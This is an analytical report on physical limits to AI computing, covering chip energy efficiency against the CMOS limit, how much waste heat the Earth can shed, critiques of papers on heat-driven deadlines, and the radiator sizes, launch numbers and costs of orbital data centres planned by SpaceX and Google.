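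Most of these gains cannot continue indefinitely. Fetching and decoding an instruction uses about 30 picojoules on an older manufacturing process, twenty times the energy of a single 16-bit multiplication and addition. Nvidia's newer instructions each perform a small matrix multiplication, which reduces this overhead to 16%, so even eliminating it would now save very little energy. The gain from skipping zeros was partly theoretical. According to Chu and colleagues, programmers mostly ignored the feature because it forced half the values to be zero, which made models less accurate.

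Manufacturers advertise much larger improvements. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Rubin systems process up to 30 times as much agentic work per megawatt as the previous generation. Peak 4-bit operations per joule rose only 1.4- to 1.8-fold between those generations, so most of the gain must come from memory, networking and software that keep the arithmetic units busy. AMD estimates that its 2026 systems are four times as efficient as its 2024 ones and aims for 20 times by 2030 (Tom's Hardware, *AMD claims its 2026 rack-scale AI solution is 4X more energy efficient*), but those figures also include memory bandwidth and software. Gains from memory, networking and software are valuable to customers, but they don't bring a chip's peak FLOP per joule closer to the physical limit.

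### When chips would reach the limit

Rubin at full power is 310 times less efficient than the 4-bit limit, so efficiency would have to double 8.3 times to reach it. How long that takes depends on which past gains continue.

| Pace of improvement | Gain per year | Doubling time | Limit reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend, including shorter formats | 35% | 2.3 years | mid-2040s |
| Ho and colleagues' 2.7-year doubling | 29% | 2.7 years | late 2040s |
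| Energy per transistor, H100 to Rubin | 14% | 5.5 years | early 2070s |
| Manufacturing process alone, by Dally's figures | 10% | 7.6 years | late 2080s |

If the true limit is five times higher or lower, the date moves by about 5 years in the first row and 18 years in the last.

The pace probably lies between the extremes, because designers can still remove overhead. A Rubin chip has about 23,000 transistors for every 4-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle. If a tenth of them switch, each operation takes 2,300 switches, about eight times the middle of Ho and colleagues' range. Closing the rest of the gap, about 40-fold, would require using less energy per switch. Dally expects another tenfold gain from number formats, skipping zeros and moving data less.

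Slower progress in efficiency would put more pressure on electricity supply well before chips reached the limit. If efficiency improved by only 14% a year, AI's power use would have to double every 10 months instead of about every 13 to keep computing capacity growing at its recent pace.

### Whether the limit is too high or too low

Chips may never reach the central estimate, which corresponds to a voltage of about 0.25 volts, wires a fifth as long as those of 2023 and a third of the capacitance per metre. The chip industry's 2022 roadmap projects much smaller improvements by 2037. Voltage falls to 0.6 volts and transistor spacing shrinks from 48 to 38 nanometres, with capacitance per metre unchanged. Together, these changes would reduce the energy needed to charge a wire only 1.7-fold.

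The estimate also leaves out memory, since it counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit. Ho and colleagues list about 5 picojoules for reading one bit from a memory chip, so reading a 16-bit number takes about 80. An H100 uses 0.7 picojoules per 16-bit operation, so it must use each number more than a hundred times before the arithmetic takes as much energy as the reading. A chip at the efficiency limit would have to use each number more than 20,000 times. Large matrix multiplications reuse numbers thousands of times, but a model answering a single user may use each parameter only once per token. Memory would have to improve a great deal for such work to benefit fully from more efficient arithmetic.

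A test chip described by Dally is nevertheless evidence that CMOS can become much more efficient. It performed 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, six times as many as a Rubin at full power, although Nvidia designed the test chip for an older manufacturing process. It achieved this at 0.46 volts, with zeros for half of its input values. The chip measured only 0.15 square millimetres and didn't have to feed data to a large model. Lowering the voltage also slowed its clock, from 1,760 megahertz to as little as 152, so a developer who wanted the best efficiency might need around ten times as many chips.

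### Alternatives to conventional silicon

Ho and colleagues restricted their limit to digital chips that work near room temperature, represent data as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and lose the energy of each signal as heat. Reversible computing would change the last condition, and other technologies would change the rest.

In-memory computing performs arithmetic where the numbers are stored, which saves the energy of moving them. According to Ho and colleagues' figures, arithmetic accounts for about 0.15 of the 0.7 picojoules an H100 uses per 16-bit operation. Even if moving data and controlling the chip used no energy, efficiency would rise only about fivefold. In-memory computing could help CMOS approach the calculated limit, but by itself it would not raise the limit much, because the calculation already ignores the energy used to read memory.

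Analog computing reduces the energy used by the arithmetic itself. An analog chip can represent numbers as currents and add them by joining wires, where a digital chip would switch hundreds of transistors. However, noise limits the analog chip's precision, and converting its results back into digital form uses energy. Brain-inspired "neuromorphic" chips often combine analog circuits with memory placed beside the logic and units that send signals only occasionally. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* argues that CMOS progress is stalling and that further gains will need fundamentally new devices. The results from Nvidia's test chip suggest that at least the next several-fold improvement will not need them.

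Light can carry data without charging a wire, so the energy needed to send a bit hardly depends on distance. Converting between electricity and light takes energy at both ends, which makes optical links most useful over longer distances. These links are already moving closer to the chips. One version of Nvidia's Spectrum-6 network switch converts signals to light beside the chip, though Chu and colleagues expect the version without this feature to be more common. Optical links reduce the energy used for communication, but CMOS circuits still do the arithmetic.

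Superconducting circuits could in principle go well beyond the CMOS limit, but cooling them to 4.2 kelvin multiplies their energy use at least 71-fold. To beat 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, a superconducting chip would therefore have to use less than 3 × 10^-18 joules per 4-bit operation, excluding cooling. The superconducting vortex memory of 2026 would use about 2 × 10^-22 joules per erasure, so that much energy would be enough for 15,000 erasures, but only at a speed about 16,000 times slower than Rubin's clock.

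None of these technologies yet does a significant share of AI computation. According to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*, the designs that have achieved real deployment are graphics chips from Nvidia and AMD, matrix processors from Google and Amazon, Cerebras's wafer-sized chips and Groq's language processors. All are digital CMOS chips.

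## Waste heat: how much computation the Earth can cool

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre becomes heat within seconds. A more efficient chip does more work with each joule, but the joule still ends up as heat. Pumps and fans can move that heat outdoors, but the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and to radiate more, the Earth must get warmer.

### Cooling chips and buildings

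The IEA reports that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and it expects another fourfold rise by 2027. A server rack the size of a large refrigerator must shed as much heat as 30 gas boilers produce. Removing 100 kilowatts of heat with a coolant that warms by 10 °C takes about 8 cubic metres of air a second, but only 2.4 litres of water, so the densest racks pump liquid through metal plates that touch the chips. Heat also limits how tightly designers can pack circuits, and therefore how small a computer can be, though this does not limit how many computers the world can have. A reader's comment on *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the growth of data centres, cites a 2003 calculation by Zhirnov and colleagues that switches at the maximum density would release 5–10 megawatts per square centimetre. The sun's surface emits about 6,000 watts per square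 centimetre.

The building must then pass the heat to the air outside, often most cheaply by evaporating water. Each kilogram that evaporates removes about 2.4 million joules, so a 1 GW site that relied on evaporation alone would use about 36 million litres a day, which could strain a dry town's supply. Removing the heat from AI's average consumption of about 33 GW this way would evaporate 0.4 cubic kilometres a year, about 0.01% of the fresh water that people withdraw. Closed systems with dry radiators use almost no water, but they are larger and need more electricity for fans, especially in hot weather. Cooling therefore adds to the cost of a data centre and restricts where companies can build it, but it does not cap the world's total computation.

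### The planet's heat budget

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts to each square metre that faces the sun. Averaged over the whole globe, including the night side, this is 340 watts per square metre. The Earth reflects 30% of it and absorbs the remaining 238 watts. To stay at a steady temperature, it must radiate the same amount to space.

Heat that people release adds to the 238 watts. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put human energy use in 2022 at 180,000 TWh. The Earth's surface measures 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, so:

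- 180,000 TWh / 8,760 hours = about 20 TW (terawatts, trillions of watts)
- 20 × 10^12 W / (5.1 × 10^14 m²) = 0.04 W per square metre
- 1 W per square metre × 5.1 × 10^14 m² = 510 TW

One extra watt per square metre would thus take about 25 times as much energy as people use now. The warming it causes follows from the Stefan–Boltzmann law, by which a body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. A small percentage rise in radiation therefore needs only a quarter of that percentage rise in temperature. The average surface temperature is 288 kelvin, or 15 °C:

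- 1 / 238 = 0.42% more radiation
- 0.42% / 4 = 0.105% higher temperature
- 0.105% × 288 K = 0.30 °C

Balbi and Lingam checked the same formula against an earlier set of climate simulations. For 1.2 watts per square metre, the formula gives 0.36 °C of warming, while the simulations gave 0.44–0.54 °C for the continental United States and western Europe.

The formula gives lower figures partly because it leaves out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. Recent climate data allow a rough estimate of their effect. According to Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, human activity in 2025 was adding 3.10 watts per square metre to the heat balance compared with 1750, mostly through greenhouse gases, and had warmed the surface by 1.37 °C. The Earth had not yet fully adjusted,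 since it was still absorbing 1.12 watts per square metre more than it radiated, on average over 2013–2025. The warming so far has therefore offset about 2 watts:

- 1.37 °C / (3.10 − 1.12) = 0.7 °C per watt per square metre

The uncertainty in the 3.10 watts, mainly from particles in the air, widens this to 0.5–1.1 °C. An extra watt of waste heat per square metre would probably warm the Earth by more than twice the simple figure of 0.3 °C.

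### Computation at one watt per square metre

One watt per square metre is a convenient benchmark because it is close to Earth's present energy imbalance, but it is not a physical limit. Releasing that much heat would therefore make a serious climate problem considerably worse. How much computation 510 TW would support depends on chip efficiency.

| Chips | FLOP per joule | Computation at 510 TW (FLOP/s) | Multiple of the September 2026 stock |
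|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2026, at 8 bits | 10^13 | 5 × 10^27 | 60,000 |
| At the CMOS limit, at 4 bits | 4.7 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^30 | 30 million |
| Near Landauer's limit, at 8 bits | 3 × 10^19 | 1.5 × 10^34 | 190 billion |

The multiples are these totals divided by the 8-bit capacity of the world's AI chips, about 8 × 10^22 FLOP/s. They are rough because the table mixes number formats and assumes that all the power reaches the chips. At today's ratio of site power to chip power, the totals would be lower by a factor of 2.5.

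The gap in power is smaller than the gap in computation. AI's average power consumption of 33 GW would have to double about 14 times to reach 510 TW. At the recent pace of roughly one doubling a year, this would happen in about 2040. It would take until 2054 if consumption doubled every two years, and until about 2070 if it tripled every five years, which is the IEA's pace.

Those dates come from extrapolating exponential growth and are poor forecasts. The 510 TW is 160 times the world's present electricity supply. If chip factories made only AI chips, at the highest rate their EUV machines could support in 2030, they would need more than 2,500 years to make enough to use that much power. Planetary heat can become a constraint this century only if machines become able to build power plants and factories far faster than people do.

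Some economists expect that kind of acceleration, and in their scenarios heat deserves more attention than it usually gets. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews objections to the idea that AI could make the economy grow many times faster than today, and finds it "very unlikely" that fundamental physical limits would prevent this, because the world is too far from them. Its examples include the speed of light, Landauer's limit and Carnot's theorem, which caps the efficiency of heat engines. The planet's heat budget is a much closer limit. If energy use grew by 30% a year, it would pass 510 TW in about 12 years. The paper's conclusion may still be right, since an economy can grow without using proportionally more energy, and a degree of warming would not by itself stop growth. But distance alone doesn't justify dismissing the heat limit.

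### Why the source of the electricity matters

Fission, fusion and fossil fuels release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei or chemical bonds, so all of it is new heat for the Earth. A typical nuclear plant turns only about a third of its heat into electricity and discards the rest on site, so a data centre that uses one joule of nuclear electricity adds about three joules of heat. If fission supplied all the power, every total in the table above would fall by two-thirds.

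Power beamed down from solar panels in orbit also adds all its energy to the Earth as heat, because the sunlight would otherwise have missed the planet. But it needs no steam turbine on the ground giving off waste heat, so each joule of electricity adds only slightly more than one joule of heat.

The ground turns most of the sunlight that reaches it into heat. Solar panels on the ground send some of that energy through a computer first, so they add heat only to the extent that they are darker than the surface they cover. Balbi and Lingam calculate that on a planet that reflects 30% of its sunlight, ideal panels, which reflect nothing and convert all the light they absorb, would add 0.3 joules of heat for each joule of electricity.

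Real panels convert only about a fifth of the sunlight that reaches them, so a solar farm must cover five times the area of an ideal one, and any darkening counts for more:

heat added per joule of electricity = (reflectivity of the ground − reflectivity of the panel) / efficiency.

| Source | Heat added per joule of electricity |
|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | about 3 joules |
| Power beamed from orbit | slightly over 1 joule |
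| Solar panels on bright desert (reflects 30%) | 1 joule |
| Solar panels on grass or soil (reflects 20%) | 0.5 joules |
| Solar panels on dark ground (reflects 10%) | about 0 |

The solar rows assume panels that reflect 10% of sunlight and are 20% efficient. They somewhat overstate the heating, because clouds and air absorb part of the light that bright ground reflects before it reaches space. Even so, a solar farm in a desert can heat the planet about as much as power from orbit would. Developers could avoid most of this heating by choosing darker sites or making other surfaces brighter.

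*Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) calls carbon-free energy a "temporary palliative" because more capacity would still heat the atmosphere. This is true of nuclear power, but wind power adds almost no heat, and solar power can add very little. Land limits solar power more than heat does. A square metre of panel in a sunny region averages about 50 watts over day and night, so 510 TW would need 10 million square kilometres of panels, slightly more than the area of the United States.

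### The claim of a 6.5-year countdown

Two papers from 2026 treat planetary heat as an urgent limit on AI. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that if computation keeps growing exponentially, its main bottleneck in the coming decades will be the Earth's capacity to absorb and shed heat. They add the heat from AI to the heat that people release now, then subtract any heat AI saves by making the rest of the economy less wasteful. For example, they estimate that computing the best routes for the world's 40,000 or more large cargo ships would take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours, while poor routes waste tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel. On those figures, each joule of computing would save around ten thousand joules of fuel.

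The idea that AI could save more heat than it releases is reasonable and might hold for some time. The paper's case for an approaching limit is weaker. The paper compares total heat with the maximum the Earth can tolerate but never gives that maximum a value, so it cannot show whether the limit is ten years away or a thousand.

The sequel does give a date. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, write that the Earth is 0.3 °C short of 1.5 °C of warming above pre-industrial levels, that warming the climate by 1 °C takes 4.76 × 10^23 joules, and that the Earth is gaining 2.19 × 10^22 joules a year. Then:

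- 0.3 × 4.76 × 10^23 = 1.42 × 10^23 joules left
- 1.42 × 10^23 / (2.19 × 10^22) = 6.5 years

This calculation does not include AI's heat. The yearly gain is the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy it absorbs and the energy it radiates. Nearly all of it is solar energy that stays because greenhouse gases slow its escape and cleaner air reflects less sunlight, although Zhu and Zhu call it "un-emitted waste heat", as if it came from engines and computers. All human energy use releases 0.04 watts per square metre, less than 4% of the imbalance of 1.12. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Earth's climate swings increasingly out of balance* (2026), the ocean alone has for two decades absorbed about 18 times as much energy each year as people use.

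AI's part is far smaller again:

- 33 × 10^9 W / (5.1 × 10^14 m²) = 0.000065 W per square metre
- 1.12 / 0.000065 = about 17,000

At today's rate, AI's heat would bring Zhu and Zhu's date forward by less than three hours. If AI's power use doubled every year for the 6.5 years, the date would come about two days sooner, or a week sooner if nuclear plants supplied all the electricity. Zhu and Zhu also describe a runaway scenario in which heat from AI uses up the margin in four to five years. For that to happen in five years, AI would have to release an average of about 200 TW from now on, ten times what all of humanity uses. This scenario is hard to reconcile with their acknowledgment that AI's heat is "currently a minor factor".

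Zhu and Zhu's date for reaching 1.5 °C is close to that of Forster, Rosen and colleagues (2026), who expect in *How a record-high 'energy imbalance' is driving global warming* that long-term warming will pass that level slightly earlier, around 2030. The dates agree partly by luck, because two differences largely cancel. Zhu and Zhu allow 0.3 °C of further warming before 1.5 °C, whereas Forster and Walsh's team finds only 0.13 °C left. But Zhu and Zhu also imply that the Earth is warming by 0.46 °C a decade, when the measured rate of human-induced warming is 0.27 °C. They expect the global ecosystem to collapse at 1.5 °C, but they take this from other work on climate tipping points, not from their own calculation.

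AI does more to warm the planet through the fuel that its power stations burn. The IEA expects data-centre emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, which suggests about 175 million tonnes a year now. People emit some 43 billion tonnes a year in total, which raises the concentration in the air by 2.6 parts per million, and each part per million traps about 0.013 watts per square metre. The data centres' share is:

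- 175 million / 43 billion × 2.6 × 0.013 = 0.00014 W per square metre, added every year

The direct heat of all data centres in 2025, about 55 GW, comes to 0.00011 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. A single year of their carbon dioxide emissions has a slightly larger warming effect. The heat stops when the machines are switched off, but much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and builds up. After ten years at the present rate, the emissions would have more than ten times the warming effect of the heat.

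### Nachtrieb and Smith's "Kelvin limit"

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, look much further ahead. Robert Nachtrieb works at MIT's business school and Steven Smith at the rocket company Blue Origin. They assume that energy demand grows at a constant rate and calculate when it would meet a series of physical limits, from the Earth's fuel reserves to the output of the sun. Each date follows from one formula:

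years until the limit = k / r,

where r is the yearly growth rate and k is the natural logarithm of how many times demand must grow. Because k is a logarithm, even a huge error in the size of a limit changes it only slightly. Doubling the growth rate, on the other hand, halves the time.

The "Kelvin limit" is the point at which waste heat raises the Earth's surface to 373 kelvin, the boiling point of water. The paper that uses this term estimates that energy use would have to grow about 22,000-fold (e^10) from 633 exajoules a year, or 20 TW, to reach the limit. At 3% a year, roughly the recent growth of electricity use, that would take 333 years. At 15% a year, which the paper attributes to AI, it would take 67 years, or until about 2090.

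The 15% case applies AI's supposed growth rate to all the energy people use, including fuel for cars, heating and steelmaking. Nachtrieb and Smith write that AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and that its demand has grown by 15% a year. But both figures describe all data centres. The 1.5% matches the IEA's figure of 415 TWh for their total use, which the IEA projects will grow by 15% a year between 2024 and 2030. The servers that mainly run AI used only about a sixth of the 415 TWh, though the IEA expects their use to grow twice as fast as the total.

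Starting from data centres alone makes a large difference:

- 415 TWh / 8,760 hours = 47 GW in 2024
- 20 TW × 22,000 = 440,000 TW at the Kelvin limit
- ln(440,000 TW / 47 GW) / 0.15 = 107 years

The date moves from about 2090 to about 2130. Elsewhere in the paper, Nachtrieb and Smith separate AI from other demand and project that it will use as much energy as the rest of the world by about 2050. Their growth rates imply the late 2050s, even if the comparison covers only electricity.

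The starting temperature needs a correction in the other direction. The formula gives a k of 10 if the Earth starts at 255 kelvin, the temperature at which it appears to radiate when seen from space. But the limit refers to the surface, which greenhouse gases keep at 288 kelvin. Starting from 288 kelvin lowers k to 9.3 and shortens the 67 years to 62.

*The Kelvin Limit* points out that the Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before it reached the boiling point, so the 67 years are an upper bound. Nachtrieb and Smith's calculation also assumes that the added energy comes from sources such as fusion, which add heat the Earth would not otherwise receive, and that growth never slows. They mention factors that might slow it, such as higher electricity prices, more efficient hardware and a shortage of training data, but leave them out of the model.

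### How much heat the Earth could tolerate

Balbi and Lingam use more meaningful thresholds. Warming of about 6 °C might be enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide. With 12 °C of warming, heat stress could make large parts of the world uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. With about 42 °C of warming, the upper atmosphere would become so moist that the planet would gradually lose its water to space. The table uses their formula without feedbacks to give the heat needed for each level of warming, and it shows the date when AI alone would release that much if it started from 33 GW in September 2026.

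| Warming | Heat (W per square metre) | Power (TW) | AI grows at Nachtrieb and Smith's 15% | AI's power doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 °C | 1 | 510 | 2091 | 2054 |
| 6 °C | 20 | 10,400 | 2111 | 2063 |
| 12 °C | 42 | 21,500 | 2116 | 2065 |
| 42 °C | 172 | 88,000 | 2125 | 2069 |
| 85 °C (boiling point) | 432 | 220,000 | 2131 | 2072 |

Feedbacks would bring each date forward, but by only one or two doubling times. The short intervals between the rows matter more. If AI's power doubled every two years, it would take 18 years for its heat to go from warming the Earth by a fraction of a degree to boiling the oceans. A civilisation growing at that speed would have little time to respond after first noticing the heat.

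Slower growth in energy use gives more time, but not much by geological standards. Balbi and Lingam find that a technological species whose energy use grows by about 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within 1,000 years of the start of that growth. Cutting waste heat tenfold would delay this by only about 230 years, the time energy use takes to grow tenfold at that rate.

To avoid this outcome, a species could stop increasing its energy use or reflect more sunlight, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere or shades in space. Offsetting one watt per square metre would mean reflecting an extra 0.3% of incoming sunlight, but offsetting the 172 watts in the table would mean reflecting about half of it, which would leave much less light for crops and solar panels. Balbi and Lingam note that reflecting sunlight also raises unresolved political and ethical problems.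 The remaining option is to move the activities that use the most energy off the planet, where equipment can radiate its heat into space without warming the Earth.

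## Computing in orbit: the plans of SpaceX and Google

A satellite in the right orbit is in sunlight almost all the time, needs no connection to a power grid, and radiates its heat into space. For these reasons SpaceX, Google and several other companies plan to put data centres in orbit. Engineers have long proposed collecting solar power in space, but sending it down to Earth is difficult. An orbital data centre avoids that problem by using the electricity on board and sending down only the results.

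Both companies plan to use dawn-dusk orbits, which pass close to the poles and follow the boundary between day and night, so that a satellite rarely enters the Earth's shadow. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, states that a panel in orbit can receive up to eight times as much solar energy a year as one on the ground at middle latitudes. Compared with a panel in a sunny region, the gain is smaller, roughly fivefold. Such a panel averages about 50 watts per square metre over day and night, and would produce about 270 in orbit.

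### SpaceX's AI1 satellite and its licence

SpaceX revealed the design of its first data-centre satellite, AI1, in June 2026. It is 20 metres tall and 70 metres across with its panels open, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026). Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) gives the satellite's power as 150 kilowatts. If all that power reached the computers, and they were as efficient as those at Colossus 2, one satellite would supply about 180 H100-equivalents, and matching Colossus 2 would take about 8,300 satellites.

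SpaceX wants to launch up to a million satellites in a constellation called Starmind. At 150 kW each, a million satellites would have a total power of 150 GW, about three times the maximum power of the world's AI chips and their supporting equipment in September 2026.

American satellite operators need permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to use radio frequencies. The agency's notice, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), describes orbits between 500 and 2,000 kilometres up. Some would follow the dawn-dusk line, but others would be tilted only 30 degrees from the equator. Satellites in the lower-tilt orbits can spend more than a third of each circuit in the Earth's shadow, where they would need large batteries or have to stop computing. SpaceX also asked the FCC to exempt it from the usual deadlines for launching satellites.

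The FCC granted part of the application on 25 November 2026 and deferred the rest. According to Marcia Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026), SpaceX must have one satellite in place by November 2033, a tenth of the constellation by November 2035, half by November 2038 and all of it by November 2040. The approved orbits reach an altitude of only 1,002 kilometres, and SpaceX may use the radio links only as a backup for controlling the satellites, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026). Lasers will carry most of the data between satellites.

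The licence is poor evidence of how much SpaceX will build, because the company could meet the first deadline with a single satellite seven years from now.

### Google's Suncatcher

Through its Suncatcher project, Google aims to have satellites exchange data fast enough to train a model together. Google's clusters on the ground give each chip a link of hundreds of gigabits a second. Commercial laser links between satellites carry only 1–100 gigabits a second. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that each link between Suncatcher's satellites would need to carry about 10 terabits a second, at least a hundred times as much as the commercial links.

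Ordinary data-centre equipment can reach that speed by sending 24 colours of light, each carrying 400 gigabits a second, through one telescope. But it needs hundreds of microwatts of light at the receiver, and a laser beam spreads as it travels. Over 5,000 kilometres, a 5-watt beam widens to at least 95 metres in radius, and a telescope 10 centimetres across catches at most 1.6 microwatts. Halving the distance quadruples the light received, so Google proposes to fly the satellites close together. The equipment would work at up to about 300 kilometres. At much shorter distances, several narrow beams fit side by side, which raises the capacity further. In a laboratory test over a short distance, Google sent 800 gigabits a second in each direction.

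The paper's example is a cluster of 81 satellites within a kilometre of a central one, at an altitude of 650 kilometres. Each follows a slightly different orbit, but all take the same time to go round the Earth, so the cluster stays together with little fuel. Its shape changes continually, and the distance between neighbours varies from about 100 to 200 metres. Light crosses the cluster in 7 microseconds, so latency would not slow training inside it.

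Answering users takes longer, because a dawn-dusk satellite passes over any place only near dawn and dusk. At other times, relays must carry the data part of the way round the world. A 10,000-kilometre detour adds about 33 milliseconds each way, which few people would notice while a model writes an answer. *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes that one constellation provide quick responses and connections to the ground while clusters in dawn-dusk orbits do the heavy computing.

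### Hardware in orbit by December 2026

The AI hardware that these companies have flown is tiny compared with what they plan to launch. On 1 October 2026, Google launched a refrigerator-sized prototype called MVP, with four of its AI chips inside a ready-made satellite from Planet Labs. The chips can run for about 15 minutes before they have to cool down, according to *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket* (Maxwell, 2026). Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027.

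Starcloud, an American start-up, put a satellite with one H100 into orbit in November 2025. SpaceX has much experience with its Starlink internet satellites, but EconoTimes noted in late November 2026 that the licence did not mean any Starmind satellite was operating. The world had about 40 million H100-equivalents on the ground.

### How large the radiators must be

Space is cold, but a vacuum carries no heat away by contact, so fans are useless. A satellite can lose heat only by radiation. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, each square metre of surface at absolute temperature T radiates εσT^4 watts, where σ is 5.67 × 10^-8 and ε, the emissivity, measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator. For a flat panel at 300 kelvin that radiates from both sides with an emissivity of 0.9:

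- 2 × 0.9 × 5.67 × 10^-8 × 300^4 = 827 W per square metre
- 150,000 W / 827 W = 181 square metres

The radiator also absorbs some heat. At an altitude of 600 kilometres, a panel edge-on to the ground would absorb about 107 watts of the Earth's infrared radiation per square metre, which raises the area needed to about 210 square metres. If one side also faced the Sun and had a white coating that absorbed 20% of the sunlight, the radiator would need about 335 square metres.

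These areas are large but practical. Google estimates that a Starlink v2 mini satellite gets 28 kilowatts from 105 square metres of solar panel, so 150 kilowatts would need about 560 square metres. The panels and radiators together would fit easily within AI1's reported dimensions, which enclose 1,400 square metres. A hotter radiator could be much smaller, since at 350 kelvin (77 °C) it would radiate 1.85 times as much heat per square metre. But the chips would have to run hotter still, and hot chips leak more current and wear out sooner.

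Moving computers to low orbit does not keep all their heat away from the Earth. Seen from 600 kilometres, the planet fills about 30% of the surrounding sky, and it catches about a quarter of the radiation from panels that stand edge-on to the ground. Solar panels also absorb much more energy than they turn into electricity. If they absorb 90% of the sunlight and convert 22%:

- 0.90 / 0.22 = 4.1 joules absorbed for each joule of electricity
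- 4.1 × 0.25 = about 1 joule sent to the Earth

Solar panels in a dawn-dusk orbit collect sunlight that would otherwise have missed the planet. A data centre in low orbit therefore heats the Earth about as much as one on the ground that runs on power beamed from space, and more than one that runs on well-sited solar panels on the ground. The effect would be negligible for 150 GW, but computing in low orbit would still be constrained by the planetary heat budget. Geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up, would nearly avoid this constraint, since less than 1% of the heat would reach the Earth.

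### Launches needed for 100 GW and 1 TW

A satellite's weight per kilowatt of power determines how many launches an orbital fleet needs. A Starlink v2 mini weighs 575 kilograms, or about 20 kilograms per kilowatt. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also list older designs, which range from 37 kilograms per kilowatt for the first Starlink to 430 for Iridium, a satellite phone network. None of these satellites carries racks of AI chips or the radiators to cool them. If radiators weighed 5 kilograms per square metre, they would add about 6 kilograms per kilowatt.

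Designers can also reduce weight. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes combining the solar cells, chips and radiator in a single panel, with copper wires linking chips half a metre apart. Google expects orbital computers to eventually move towards similar designs. The calculations below still assume 20 kilograms per kilowatt, so an AI1 would weigh about 3 tonnes.

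They also assume that Starship, SpaceX's giant reusable rocket, will carry 200 tonnes, the figure in Google's paper, and that satellites last five years. For 100 GW:

- 10^8 kW × 20 kg = 2 million tonnes
- 2 million / 200 = 10,000 launches
- 10,000 / 5 = 2,000 launches a year just to replace old satellites

| Capacity in orbit | Total mass | Launches to build it | Launches a year to maintain it |
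|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GW | 2 million tonnes | 10,000 | 2,000 (5 or 6 a day) |
| 1 TW | 20 million tonnes | 100,000 | 20,000 (55 a day) |

If satellites weigh twice as much, or the rocket carries half as much, every number of launches doubles.

The deadlines in SpaceX's licence imply similar rates. Between November 2035 and November 2038 the company would have to launch 400,000 satellites, which would take 2,000 Starship launches a year. The last two years would require 3,750 launches a year, or ten a day, not counting those needed to replace the earliest satellites.

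Google's paper considers a much lower rate, averaging about 180 Starship launches a year until 2035. Those launches would carry 36,000 tonnes of satellites a year, with a total power of 1.8 GW, and could sustain only 9 GW in orbit. Even if AI's power use doubled only every two years from its 2026 average of 33 GW, it would reach about 750 GW by the autumn of 2035, and the 9 GW in orbit would be little more than 1% of that.

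Launches could grow quickly after that. If SpaceX reached 360 launches a year by 2035 and then doubled the rate every two years, it would pass 2,000 a year in about 2040 and 20,000 around 2047. The launch rate could therefore keep orbital computing small in the 2030s, but it would be much less of an obstacle by mid-century.

### Whether orbit would be cheaper

SpaceX predicted in its application that orbit would soon become the cheapest place to run AI. Scientific American noted that the company gave few details about the satellites or their cost. SpaceX warned investors that its orbital computing plans were unproven and might never become commercially viable, according to a Reuters report cited by Via Satellite (2026).

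Google's analysis is more limited but states its assumptions. It compares the cost of launching a satellite, per kilowatt of power, with the cost of electricity for a data centre on the ground. At $3,600 per kilogram, roughly the current price on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, launching a Starlink v2 mini satellite costs $14,700 per kilowatt per year over its five-year life. At $200 per kilogram, this falls to about $810, within the range of $570 to $3,000 that American data centres pay for electricity.

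Whether launch gets that cheap is uncertain. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues find that SpaceX's price per kilogram has fallen by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched has doubled. They start from $1,800 per kilogram, the price on the larger Falcon Heavy, and 400 tonnes launched:

- ln(1,800 / 200) / ln(1 / 0.8) = 9.85 doublings
- 400 × 2^9.85 = about 370,000 tonnes, or roughly 1,800 Starship launches

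The paper acknowledges that its result depends heavily on the starting point. Starting from the Falcon 9 price of $3,600 per kilogram, with the same 400 tonnes, takes 13 doublings and about 16,000 launches. Google's other method adds up the costs of building, refurbishing and fuelling Starship. The total depends mainly on how often SpaceX can reuse its rockets. It is about $460 per kilogram if every rocket flies only once, at most $60 if each part flies ten times, and about $15 if each part flies a hundred times.

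| Cost of launch per kilogram | Cost of launching 1 kW of satellite |
|---|---|
| $3,600 | $72,000 |
| $200 | $4,000 |
| $60 | $1,200 |
| $15 | $300 |

On the ground, five years of electricity costs about $4,400 per kilowatt, compared with $40,000 to $50,000 for the data centre itself. Launching the equipment at today's prices would more than double the total cost. At $200 per kilogram, launch would cost about as much as the electricity it replaced, and the satellite's panels, radiators, lasers and engines would add to that. Even if launches were free, moving to orbit would save only about a tenth of the total cost through electricity, plus any savings on land and buildings.

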